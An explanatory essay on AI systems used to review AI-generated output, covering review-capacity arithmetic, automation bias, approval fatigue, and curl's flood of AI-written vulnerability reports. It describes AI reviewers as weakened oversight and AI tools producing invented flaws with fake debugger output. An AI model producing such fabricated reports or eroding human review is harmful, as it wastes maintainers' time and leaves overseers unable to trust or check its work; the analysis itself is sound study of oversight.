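# Using AI to Handle the Work That AI Creates: Review Overload, Lost Understanding and Stopping Rules

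## What does it mean to hand an AI-created burden to another AI?

Generative AI has made it easy to produce bug reports, program code, journal articles and forum posts. Checking them still takes effort, usually from someone other than the person who generated them. Organisations that cannot keep up increasingly give the checking to a second AI system. This sometimes works, but the second system may also create more work or leave the people in charge with less understanding of what is going on.

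In a hypothetical example, two engineers at a small accounting software company read the bug reports that customers send in, about twenty a week.

1. Customers start using an AI tool that drafts fault reports. The company now receives 200 a week.
2. The engineers have fifteen hours a week for this and need fifteen minutes to read a report properly, so they get through 60. The rest pile up.
3. The company installs an AI filter, which processes all 200, discards 170 and passes on 30, each with a summary.
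4. Customers complain that the filter threw out real faults. Someone now has to go through a sample of the discarded reports, answer the complaints and adjust the filter's instructions. The engineers, meanwhile, read summaries.

This example illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. The *burden* is the work that AI output creates for someone else, such as checking, sorting, correcting or replying. The engineers' fifteen hours are their *review capacity*, the hours of adequate human checking available in a given period. The filter performs *triage*, sorting incoming items by whether they are real and how urgent they are. It is also a *layer*, an AI system that filters, reviews or summarises AI output before it reaches the people responsible for it. Its *escalation rate*, the share of items it passes on to a person, is 15%. If ten of the thirty reports that reach the engineers describe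 no real fault, those ten are *false positives*, items wrongly flagged as problems.

### Three conditions

The example meets three conditions, which together define the pattern:

1. The burden comes from AI output.
2. The response to the burden is more AI.
3. The response creates a new burden, or it moves people away from the material they answer for.

Ordinary automation usually lacks the first two conditions. A letter-sorting machine, for example, handles letters written by people, not by another machine. Many machines also lack the last condition, since nobody needs to add up a column again after a calculator has done it. Others do meet it, as was clear in factories and cockpits decades ago.

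Unlike a calculator, an AI filter needs checking. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), an analysis of overloaded institutions such as patent offices and courts, gives the reason: "Verification by a probabilistic system must itself be verified." If people decide which submissions deserve a careful reading, they use up the hours that this sorting was meant to save. If an AI system decides, its mistakes enter the process. Adding another AI checker helps less when the two have *correlated errors*, meaning that they tend to make the same mistakes on the same items. Naito restricts the argument to fields where no mechanical or formal check can establish correctness, and where a person or organisation remains accountable.

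Handing an AI-created burden to another AI is not necessarily a mistake. The argument shows only that some new checking is necessary, and this may take less time than the checking it replaces. In the example, the filter spares the engineers more than forty hours of reading a week, so if supervising it takes three, the company comes out ahead, at least in hours.

Handing the burden to another AI can, however, increase it. On GitHub, the largest open-source software community, contributors submit proposed code changes, called *pull requests*, for review before a maintainer merges them. In February 2025 GitHub introduced Copilot Reviewer, an AI system that comments on pull requests but leaves the final decision to a human maintainer. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, treated the launch as a natural experiment. Projects that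 adopted the reviewer saw a sharp rise in pull requests and more review work for maintainers. Human contributions later declined, but the extra pull requests from automated accounts kept coming, and those took longer to review and merge. One likely reason for the initial rise is that instant feedback makes contributing easier.

This is good evidence that an AI reviewer can add to the workload it was meant to reduce, but weaker evidence about AI responding to AI, because most of the automated accounts followed fixed rules. Xu and colleagues counted only 13 AI agents among the 119, and these accounted for 1.7% of pull requests.

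People can also end up reviewing a smaller share of the material without any visible backlog. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied one company as its pull requests increased. The share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The proportion of pull requests merged stayed about the same, so the added code shipped.

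### What the pattern is not

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as AI assisting its own research and development, which yields better systems that assist still more, and so on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds the test that the gains of one cycle must increase the capacity for further gains, which a growing AI share of the work does not by itself show. The accounting company's filter fails that test because it could run for ten years without improving any AI model. Conversely, an AI system could find a faster way to train models, and an automated benchmark could confirm the gain, without giving anyone more to review.

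The boundary is slightly unclear because researchers use the term "self-improvement" loosely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found it applied to everything from a model revising its own answer to systems that conduct AI research autonomously.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes model collapse as the decline of generative models as developers train each generation on more and more AI-generated material. Keeping real data in the training set and adding to it can mitigate the decline. That remedy wouldn't help two engineers with 200 reports to read, because a model that had never trained on AI output could have created the same backlog. Model collapse could also occur without giving anyone more to review.

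### Bainbridge's ironies

The best account of why watching a machine is hard is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, which discusses industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge starts with designers who think human operators are unreliable and so automate as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which are essentially checking that the machine works and taking over when it does not.

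Taking over from an automatic controller requires skill, which fades without use, so an operator who has spent years watching the controller run the plant may be a beginner again. It also requires knowing the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone responding to an alarm has not had that time. The alarm has also probably sounded because something unusual is wrong, so the operator needs more skill than on an average day.

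Watching is no easier, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, and then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge wrote of "alarms on alarms". Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A worse difficulty is that the company installed the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, then asked the operator to confirm that its decisions are correct. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". The operator can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable.

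She did not conclude that plants should give up automation. In one experiment she reviewed, computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In another, an autopilot helped in a busy cockpit simulator. Her remedies included a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, if that was not possible, practice on simulators. She suggested that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to intervene.

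Not quite all of this applies to AI output. Bainbridge's operator is bored, whereas the engineer with 200 reports is overwhelmed, and the half-hour limit is a finding about watching screens on which little happens. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the core of it still applies to AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement. Users approve one request after another until they stop paying attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue.

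One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions partway through a running plan. This difference is a reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't show that adaptation will fail.

Even an alert, skilled reviewer may defer to the machine. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes between following wrong advice and failing to act because the system gave no prompt. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on the first of these errors. Twenty-seven radiologists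 rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so the results are better evidence of deference than of what would happen in a hospital.

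*Skill erosion*, the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task, happens more slowly; Mitchell and colleagues cite early studies of it among AI users. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes it from "never-skilling", where a beginner never develops the ability because AI does the work that would have taught it. Bainbridge also foresaw this. The automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and later operators could not be expected to have them. In *AI and the ironies of automation*, a software engineer's rereading of her paper, Friedrichsen points out that the people now supervising AI agents also learned the work by doing it, which hides the problem for a while.

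### Time, ability, and knowing where to look

Overload, deference and fading skill take different things away from people, and the remedies differ accordingly.

One possible loss is *time to check*. The two engineers understand the reports but have only fifteen hours to check them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that in AI research, the volume of output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts. More staff would help, and so would a *stopping rule*, a condition set in advance that, when met, limits or halts further output or automation. For instance, the company could close its web form whenever sixty reports are waiting.

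Extra hours don't help someone who has lost the *ability to check*. Their skills may have eroded, or the work may be too difficult for anyone to check, however well practised. *Scalable oversight* means methods of supervising AI systems whose work exceeds what people can check directly. *Comprehension* is a demanding standard for the ability to check. It requires that a responsible person can explain, without AI help, what a system does, why, and how it fails. An engineer who can repeat the filter's summary of a fault but cannot explain the fault does not meet this standard.

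People can also lose *knowledge of what needs checking*. Even with a free afternoon and all their old skill, the engineers will not open the discarded report about a rounding error in the tax module, because they do not know it exists. Code reviewers can lose this knowledge in a different way. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what practitioners write about the subject, records the complaint that AI-written code comes with no explanation of its purpose and no author to ask, so a reviewer cannot tell which parts were deliberate. The remedy is for somebody to keep reading a sample of the raw material.

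The filter in the example frees up time for checking but leaves people knowing less about what needs to be checked. This tradeoff is easy to miss because a short queue looks like success.

Having all three is still not enough for control. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), also requires that the overseer have the power to intervene. They warn that a person without this power is responsible for preventing harm but unable to prevent it.

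### The compiler comparison

The best argument for letting machines check machines is that programmers stopped inspecting compiler output long ago and were right to. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. Anil Dash, a longtime programmer, recalls in *Coding agents as the new compilers* (2026) that some old-school coders at first checked the low-level code their tools produced, but stopped as they learned to trust the system. Dash thinks the same may happen with AI-written code, and that people could then focus on the problem they want to solve. The software company StrongDM has already made this its policy. Its rules, as McCarthy reports in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026), are that humans must not write code and must not review it.

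Dependence on compilers has worked well, but programmers have never trusted them blindly. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing compilers with randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested produced wrong code without warning at some point. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson showed that a compiler could contain a back door that no inspection of its source code would reveal. He suggested that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software.

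Depending on compilers was reasonable partly because they behave consistently and partly because they have a clear specification. The rules of a programming language define what a program means, so a compiler that changes the meaning has a bug. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), from the software security firm Trail of Bits, contrasts this with asking a language model to "fix the authentication bug", which leaves open what the bug is and what would count as fixed. The same model may also answer the same request differently on another day.

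A request can look exact and still leave something out. Three leading models from late 2025 translated a one-line C function that adds 1 to a number into Python, and none mentioned that the two languages treat very large numbers differently. Newer models may well mention it, but they still could not determine from the code which behaviour the original programmer relied on.

*Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy* (Eline, 2026) emphasizes the remaining safeguard, which was having experts who understand the machine. When someone reports a compiler bug, the compiler's developers can find the faulty lines, fix them and add a test so that the bug does not return. Nobody can do the same with the billions of numerical weights inside a language model.

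Trail of Bits gives an example of how such an expert helps. After Vendetect, the firm's tool for detecting copied code, crashed for a user, the AI model Claude submitted a detailed diagnosis and a long pull request. The change stopped the crash, but the tool also stopped producing results. The reviewer, who had written the original function, knew that the flaw Claude described could not occur and traced the crash to two files whose names differed only in capitalization.

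Some of these safeguards can be rebuilt around AI-written code. Dash's proposal includes written specifications, automated tests, and human tests with a named person accountable for them. That is much closer to a compiler than an unread pull request is. It is much harder to see what could serve as the specification for a customer's fault report or a journal article, which must be judged on whether it is true and worth anyone's attention.

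## Why does review fall behind, and what does an AI reviewer change?

Review falls behind when the work of checking grows faster than the hours available for it. Naito writes the limit as a simple constraint:

V × L ≤ C

The review load is V × L, where V is the number of items that need accountable review in a given period and L is the reviewer time each item needs for a proper check. C is the review capacity. At the accounting company, 200 reports a week at a quarter of an hour each make a load of 50 hours against a capacity of 15 hours, so the engineers can properly review only 30% of the reports.

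They could instead read all 200 at four and a half minutes each. This would hide the shortfall but probably lead to worse decisions. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Overload also distorts an institution's feedback, because the institution learns mostly about the errors its reviewers catch, and hurried reviewers catch a smaller share.

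### When load overtakes capacity

Naito then asks how long the constraint can hold if load grows at a compound rate while capacity grows linearly, as it would if an organisation hired the same number of reviewers every year. After t years:

load = W₀ × (1 + g)^t

capacity = C₀ × (1 + a × t)

W₀ and C₀ are the starting load and capacity. The annual growth rate of load, g, combines growth in the number of items with growth in the time each one takes, so if both rise by 14% a year, load rises by about 30%. The variable a is the capacity added each year, as a fraction of C₀.

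Load catches up with capacity after T years, when the two expressions are equal. Taking logarithms gives:

T = [ln(s) + ln(1 + a × T)] / ln(1 + g)

Here s is the initial slack, C₀ divided by W₀. T appears on both sides of the equation, so finding it takes trial and error. If load starts below capacity and g is above zero, there is exactly one answer, because repeated multiplication eventually exceeds repeated addition.

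Before its customers had the AI tool, the accounting company received 20 reports a week, a load of 5 hours against a capacity of 15, so s was 3. If load had then grown by 30% a year instead of jumping tenfold, it would have passed capacity after 4.2 years with no new staff. Adding an hour and a half of weekly capacity every year (a = 0.1) would have extended that to about six years.

If review load grows 30% a year, it doubles every 2.6 years, so doubling capacity delays overload by that long. Permanently cutting load by 95% delays it by only 11.4 years, the time load takes to grow twentyfold. These figures are Naito's and are exact if capacity otherwise stays flat.

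The table applies the same formula to the accounting company, assuming that it hires nobody beyond the change shown.

| Change at the start | Years until load passes capacity |
|---|---|
| None (load grows 30% a year) | 4.2 |
| Capacity doubles | 6.8 |
| Growth of load falls to 15% | 7.9 |
| Load falls by 95%, then grows 30% a year | 15.6 |
| Growth of load falls to 5% | 22.5 |
| Growth of load falls to zero | Never |

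Raising capacity or cutting load once adds a fixed number of years before load exceeds capacity, while lowering the growth rate multiplies the years that remain. To last 22.5 years by hiring alone, the company would need more than 120 times its starting capacity. A large enough one-off cut can still gain more time than a modest fall in growth, as the table shows. But if load keeps compounding while capacity stays flat or grows linearly, load will eventually exceed capacity despite any one-off change.

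Capacity could also compound at a rate h each year, in which case load overtakes it only if g is larger than h. With load growing at 30% and capacity at 20%, the company's load would overtake its capacity after 13.7 years. Matching 30% growth with people alone would be hard, because a staff of 100 reviewers would have to grow to nearly 1,400 within ten years.

Delays start well before load reaches capacity, because work arrives unevenly. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to AI-assisted work. In its model, other things equal, the average wait is proportional to u/(1 − u), where u is the share of capacity in use. This factor is 1 at 50% use, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. At 100% or more, the wait grows without limit.

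### What an AI reviewer does to the arithmetic

Suppose an AI system reviews 1,000 items a week and escalates 5% of them to people. If each of those 50 items takes 30 minutes to review, people spend 25 hours a week on them. If volume rises to 10,000 items and the escalation rate stays the same, they need 250 hours. To keep the work at 25 hours, the rate would have to fall to 0.5% at 10,000 items and 0.05% at 100,000.

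An AI reviewer that escalates 5% of items to humans is equivalent to Naito's 95% cut in load, provided that the escalated items take no longer than the average item used to. If volume grows by 30% a year, this delays overload by at most 11.4 years, and by less once the time spent supervising the AI is counted. After that, somebody has to lower the escalation rate again. Naito proves more generally that when demand compounds and human review capacity stays fixed, the backlog stays bounded only if the share of items admitted to human review falls towards zero.

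If the number of items keeps growing but people can review only a fixed number, the escalation rate must eventually fall, whether or not the AI reviewer has improved enough to justify it. Suppose 2% of items need a person's judgment and people have time to review 50. Among 1,000 items, 20 need a person's judgment, and people can review them all. Among 10,000 items, 200 do, so the AI reviewer decides at least 150 cases that it should have escalated.

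Even a well-run organisation might let more errors through to avoid delay. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) models an AI filter that passes risky cases to a fixed team of experts. The policy that minimises total cost escalates fewer cases as the backlog grows. It escalates more when the filter becomes less reliable, which gives the same team more work. Beyond a certain combination of case volume and filter unreliability, no policy can maintain safety standards without the queue growing indefinitely.

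Bartolucci and Vivo find the same pressure on people who review AI drafts. In their model, a draft is worth checking only if its probability of containing an error is above

θ / (κ × K)

where θ is the cost of the delay that a unit of review time causes to everything else in the queue, κ is how effective review is at catching errors, and K is the cost of an error that gets through. Congestion raises θ, so reviewers wave through riskier drafts. In one calculation, risky drafts became more common, the queue lengthened, and the threshold for checking rose from about 11% to 33%. The reviewers in this model are neither lazy nor prone to automation bias. They skip checks because checking would hold up other work.

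The escalation rate therefore cannot be chosen separately from the number of staff, as *SARC* (2026), a governance framework for AI agents, points out. Escalation is also useless if the human answer arrives after the action has become irreversible. In such cases, the framework requires the system to treat the action as denied.

People can also check a random sample of the items the AI reviewer dismissed. If a sample of 300 contains no serious mistakes, one can be about 95% confident that the rate of serious mistakes among all dismissed items is below 1%, whether the system dismissed ten thousand items or ten million. The amount of checking therefore doesn't grow with volume. But this only estimates the rate and doesn't find the individual mistakes, and a rate just under 1% would mean almost 100,000 serious mistakes among ten million dismissed items.

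### When handled items create new ones

So far, every item has come from outside. At the accounting company, the filter's decisions also led to complaints, which somebody had to answer. A small model, offered purely as an illustration, shows how much this can matter. If each handled item creates r new items on average, 100 original items become:

100 + 100r + 100r² + … = 100 / (1 − r)

With r at 0.5, the first hundred create 50 more, those create 25, and the total approaches 200. With r at 0.9, the total approaches 1,000. At r = 1, every round creates another hundred and the total grows without limit. Above 1, each round is larger than the last. Small changes in r matter most just below 1, so going from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the total from 500 to 1,000.

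If the new items take as long as the old ones, the load becomes V × L / (1 − r). An r of 0.5 doubles the load, which has the same effect as halving capacity. At 30% annual growth, the load then exceeds capacity 2.6 years sooner. With an r of 0.9, it does so 8.8 years sooner.

False positives raise r, as do wrongly rejected items that people resubmit and faulty fixes that need fixing. An AI reviewer can raise it directly by producing findings that each need a response. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates teams of people and AI agents in which AI review services file their findings as new bugs. Its agents also escalate more often per completed piece of work as technical debt (accumulated flaws and shortcuts that make software harder to change) builds up. Both effects are assumptions of the simulation, not measurements. Xu and colleagues found that GitHub projects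 received more pull requests after adopting an AI reviewer, which is evidence of added inflow but does not give a value for r.

Overload can raise r too, because hurried reviewers let through more errors, some of which come back as new work. More careful review and more accurate AI lower r. So does fixing the cause of a problem instead of handling each case, since one correction to the filter's instructions might prevent fifty similar complaints. When people give up, as a customer who never gets an answer eventually does, r falls even though nothing has been solved. This is one reason r is unlikely to stay above 1 for long.

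Rework can lengthen a queue even when r is far below 1. In Bartolucci and Vivo's main example, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, a person spends half an hour reviewing a draft, but 15% of drafts contain an error that the reviewer misses and that later takes about two hours and twenty minutes to fix. The average time per task is 51 minutes, 15% less than by hand, but the occasional long repair delays every task behind it. If a team working by hand would be busy half the time, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 with AI. AI shortens the wait only if the team would be busy more than about 76% of the time by hand. At 90%, it reduces the wait from about five hours to three.

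AI can therefore help an overloaded team keep up only if review plus expected rework takes less human time than doing the task by hand. On the same figures, if tasks arrive 10% faster than the team can handle them manually, it must route more than 61% of them through AI to keep the queue from growing indefinitely. If they arrive 20% faster, even routing all of them through AI is not enough.

### The economic version

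Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the argument to the whole economy. They give every task two costs, which in simplified form are:

cost to automate = difficulty / (compute × knowledge)

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay / experience

Difficulty here means how much information the task involves. Feedback delay is the time before a mistake becomes visible, which is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. Experience lets an expert foresee a bad outcome without waiting for it. Doubling the available computing power halves the cost of automating every task but does not change the cost of verifying it.

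A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than a worker's wage. It can afford to verify the result when verification costs less than some budget, which depends on how much the firm stands to lose from a mistake. This divides work into four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

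As computing power grows, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. Tasks in the left column become useful automation that people can check, while those in the right column become AI work that nobody checks, because the firm keeps the savings and other people bear much of the risk. Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify.

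Two feedback effects widen the gap between what AI produces and what people can verify. As AI takes over work, fewer people gain the experience needed to check it, so verification becomes more expensive. And when experts correct AI output, they produce training data that makes their field cheaper to automate. Better monitoring could narrow the gap by shortening the feedback delay, deliberate practice by rebuilding experience, and legal liability by giving firms a reason to spend more on verification.

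The model is useful for seeing which changes would help, but it does not establish that verification will fall behind. It assumes the asymmetry by including computing power in one formula but not in the formula for verification cost. When Catalini and colleagues let AI do the verifying, that cost also falls as computing power grows, and more tasks appear to be verified. They then add a penalty for correlated errors, which they assume to be large. Whether AI verification helps or harms depends on the size of this penalty, which they do not estimate.

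*NOVA* (2026), a theoretical analysis of discovery by AI, considers a fixed budget that must cover both generating and checking each candidate result. When checking costs much more than generating, cheaper generation barely increases the number of candidates the budget can cover. Suppose generating a candidate costs a cent, checking it costs $10, and the budget is $1,000, which covers about 100 candidates. Making generation free would still leave the number at about 100, while halving the cost of checking would raise it to about 200.

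Better AI could make papers easier to check as well as easier to produce. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) gives two reasons not to rely on this. First, better AI lets one person produce many more plausible papers, while even a better checker must still work through them one at a time. Second, even if the best models become reliable, people can still submit the output of worse ones. The first reason seems weaker, because many copies of an automated checker can run at once.

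### Where the argument holds

Naito (2026) originally made a stronger claim in *The Supervision Paradox*, which treated human capacity as biologically limited and AI output as growing without end. It concluded that autonomous use of AI would shrink in fields where mistakes have severe consequences. The later version of the argument is harder to dismiss because it allows capacity to grow, but it still holds only if submission is open, capacity grows slowly and humans are accountable.

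Journals, courts and patent offices receive whatever the public sends them. When a hospital uses AI to help diagnose its own patients, the number of patients determines the volume instead, and Naito excludes such cases. A software company can tell its own staff to generate less code, so its overload is partly a choice.

Even where anyone can submit work, the evidence that load has risen is better than the evidence that it compounds. Naito cites a study of more than two million preprints, in which authors who adopted language models increased their output by 24% to 89%. This is a one-time rise, so an institution with three times the capacity it needs could absorb even the 89% and still use less than two thirds of its capacity. Naito estimates that such rises might produce 10% to 27% annual growth while adoption spreads. Some fields are growing faster. Mathematics submissions to the preprint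 server arXiv were 33.5% higher in January to August 2026 than a year earlier. There is no direct evidence on whether each item takes longer to review. Compound growth may be temporary, but four or five years of it would be enough to overwhelm the accounting company.

Accountability is a matter of law and policy, so it can change. StrongDM removes the load on human reviewers by forbidding humans to review code. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to skip expert checks wherever they face little liability. There, the shortage of review capacity would not produce a queue, because the output would go into use without waiting for review.

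Whether review falls behind depends mostly on whether AI review counts as capacity. AI reviewers run on computers, like the systems that produce the output, so their capacity could grow equally fast. If people could fully trust them, h would keep up with g and the overrun would never happen. Mechanical checking has the same effect where it is possible. But Naito argues that AI review must itself be checked, in the end by an accountable person with limited time.

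But that final check need not grow with output. People could test an AI reviewer on samples from time to time, just as a laboratory calibrates its thermometer periodically instead of repeating every reading. This works only if the reviewer stays as reliable as it was when tested. Wang and Rachev note that reliability drifts as the incoming material changes, and that retraining can take weeks.

People must also be able to tolerate the mistakes that remain. Naito gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI, while better screening halves its error rate. The agency therefore makes 50% more harmful approvals. That is a serious problem if it approves drugs, even though it also approves many more good ones. For a forum filtering out spam, halving the error rate is probably just an improvement.

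## What happened when AI-written security reports reached software projects?

The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that runs in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. Anyone can report a suspected *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and a team of seven experienced maintainers assesses the reports. From April 2019 to January 2026, curl also ran a *bug bounty*, which paid people for the vulnerabilities they found. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and leads its development, has published figures during this time.

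### Invented reports

Stenberg writes in *Tag Archives* that curl's bug bounty had brought in 415 reports by January 2024. Sixty-four described real vulnerabilities, 77 described ordinary bugs or something similar, and the rest were neither. Most of the worthless reports had been easy to recognise, but AI-written ones took longer to reject because they were tidy, detailed and in good English. One report from December 2023 claimed that curl could write past the end of a block of memory, and included a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times in nineteen minutes without finding the flaw, then questioned the reporter until the afternoon before closing the case.

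Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, an account of a talk by Stenberg, describes a more elaborate report from May 2025. It described a supposed attack on curl's handling of the web protocol HTTP/3 and included a demonstration and debugger output, but the function it named did not exist and the debugger session was fake.

In 2025 Stenberg estimated that checking one of these reports took three or four people half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. He counted three or four reports a week in some months of that year. In one week of December, as he wrote in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*, twelve arrived through the main channel and the team confirmed none. The share of reports that turned out to be real vulnerabilities fell from above 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025.

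Stenberg tried to discourage AI-written reports. He added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming had some effect, though not enough.

### The bounty ends and accurate reports arrive

curl stopped paying on 31 January 2026, in the hope that without money there would be less reason to make things up. Money could not have been the whole explanation. HackerOne, the platform that hosted the programme, found that curl's volume had risen sharply over the past year while other open-source programmes that paid bounties, such as Ruby's and Node's, had seen flat or slightly falling numbers.

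At the same time, curl left HackerOne and began taking reports through GitHub. Fewer reports came in, although Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, noted that some invented reports were already arriving there. GitHub also proved awkward because maintainers could not publish invalid reports or leave notes hidden from the reporter. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without paying rewards. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, called the return correcting a mistake.

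Reports then came in about twice as fast as in 2025, but most were now good. In April, Stenberg's *Tag Archives* put the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15% to 16%. When someone asked what curl had done differently, he replied, under his username bagder (2026), "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Curl had in fact just dropped its rewards, but that cannot explain why maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend.

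| Period | Reports to curl | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to January 2024 | Fewer than two a week | 15% |
| 2025 | Three or four a week in some months | Below 5% |
| April and May 2026 | About double the 2025 rate, or more than one a day by late May | 15–16% in April |

By November curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, almost as many as the 87 that the bounty produced in nearly seven years.

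### Why accurate reports did not lighten the load

Curl had more reports to reject each week even though its confirmation rate rose, because the number of reports roughly doubled. In round numbers, 3.5 reports a week at a 5% confirmation rate gives one vulnerability every six weeks and just over three rejections a week. Seven reports a week at 15% gives one vulnerability and six rejections a week.

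A confirmed vulnerability also takes more work than an invented one. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) lists the steps that follow a report: verifying the claim, judging its importance, writing a patch, working out when the bug entered the code, writing a public advisory, and discussing all this with the reporter and the team. By May this work filled almost all of Stenberg's working days, and for the first time his wife raised concerns about his hours.

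Stenberg (2026) says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the slides of an October talk, that assessing a report takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. He adds that better reports take more time. In Naito's constraint, both V and L had risen. The evidence on L is an experienced maintainer's judgment, not a timing study, but this kind of evidence was missing for patent offices and journals.

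Much of the review time goes to deciding whether a real bug is also a vulnerability. During most of 2026, about 43% of reports described a real bug that posed no security risk. AI tools try strange combinations of curl's many options until something unexpected happens, often in a sequence that no real application would use. Stenberg finds the tools weak at judging whether a bug is a vulnerability and how serious it is, though he says human reporters are no better.

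curl cannot simply dismiss the minor cases. Vulnerabilities receive an entry in a public catalogue called CVE, and if curl refuses an entry to a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and another body will issue one. Every entry creates work for people who use the software, too, because they have to decide whether to act on it.

Projects also receive duplicate reports, because different people run the same tools on the same code. The private security mailing list for the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, received two or three reports a week in 2024 and five to ten a day by early 2026. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* recounts that in May the kernel's creator, Linus Torvalds, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable". He thinks secrecy makes the problem worse, because people who report to a private list cannot see each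 other's reports. *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026), published in Adventures in Nodeland, a newsletter by a maintainer of the Node.js software platform, quotes his remarks on this.

Few reports include a fix. Torvalds asked people who find bugs with AI to read the documentation and write a patch before sending anything.

Pull requests have caused curl much less trouble. Around 200 automated jobs build and test each proposed change, so nobody needs to look at one until it passes. Vulnerability reports have no equivalent test. The closest substitute is a working demonstration, which GitHub now requires for reports about its own products. Chromium's *Shepherding AI Reports*, a guide for the people who triage reports about the Chrome browser, tells them to skip the prose and look for a plausible demonstration or a valid record of the crash. If an AI-written report has neither, they need not analyse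 it in detail. This check works well against invented flaws but helps less with curl's current problem, because AI tools now produce good demonstrations, and a demonstration can show that a bug is real without showing that it endangers anyone.

Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, announced that curl would handle no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, except for customers with paid support contracts. The maintainers rested, reviewed pull requests that had been waiting and worked on neglected code. No emergency arose, and Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. But it did not reduce the flow of reports for long, and by October he was again describing the main maintainers as overloaded.

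### AI on the receiving side

curl's maintainers now use AI heavily themselves. In the eight to ten months before May 2026, AI code analysers from Aisle, ZeroPath and OpenAI led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes. AI review bots also comment on pull requests, and on complicated changes they often find another problem or two after the human reviewers have run out. People still decide what goes into curl. One of Stenberg's reasons is that he wants to know how it works, which helps him to find faults and make decisions about its design.

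AI analysers search for flaws before an outsider reports them, so they don't filter the reports maintainers receive, and they create work of their own. In autumn 2025, two researchers using AI analysers sent curl more than 400 suspected problems within a few weeks. The first list had over 200 entries and led to about 50 fixes. In May 2026, a scan of curl by Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding security flaws, listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which the security team accepted one after several hours' work.

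Curl received a larger batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities on 5 November, shortly after it joined a free scanning service run by Anthropic. Stenberg reports in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. They classed 36 as plain bugs and three as not bugs at all. The remaining claim's suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability that the claim described. Some suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix.

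Stenberg reasoned that if curl had not asked for the scan, other people with similar tools would have sent in the same findings one by one. That is a good argument for joining, although he is ready to reconsider if the findings stay this trivial. But an Anthropic researcher had already used the same scanner in September to find one of curl's worst flaws in years, which could in rare circumstances let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. curl brought its next release forward by two weeks to fix it.

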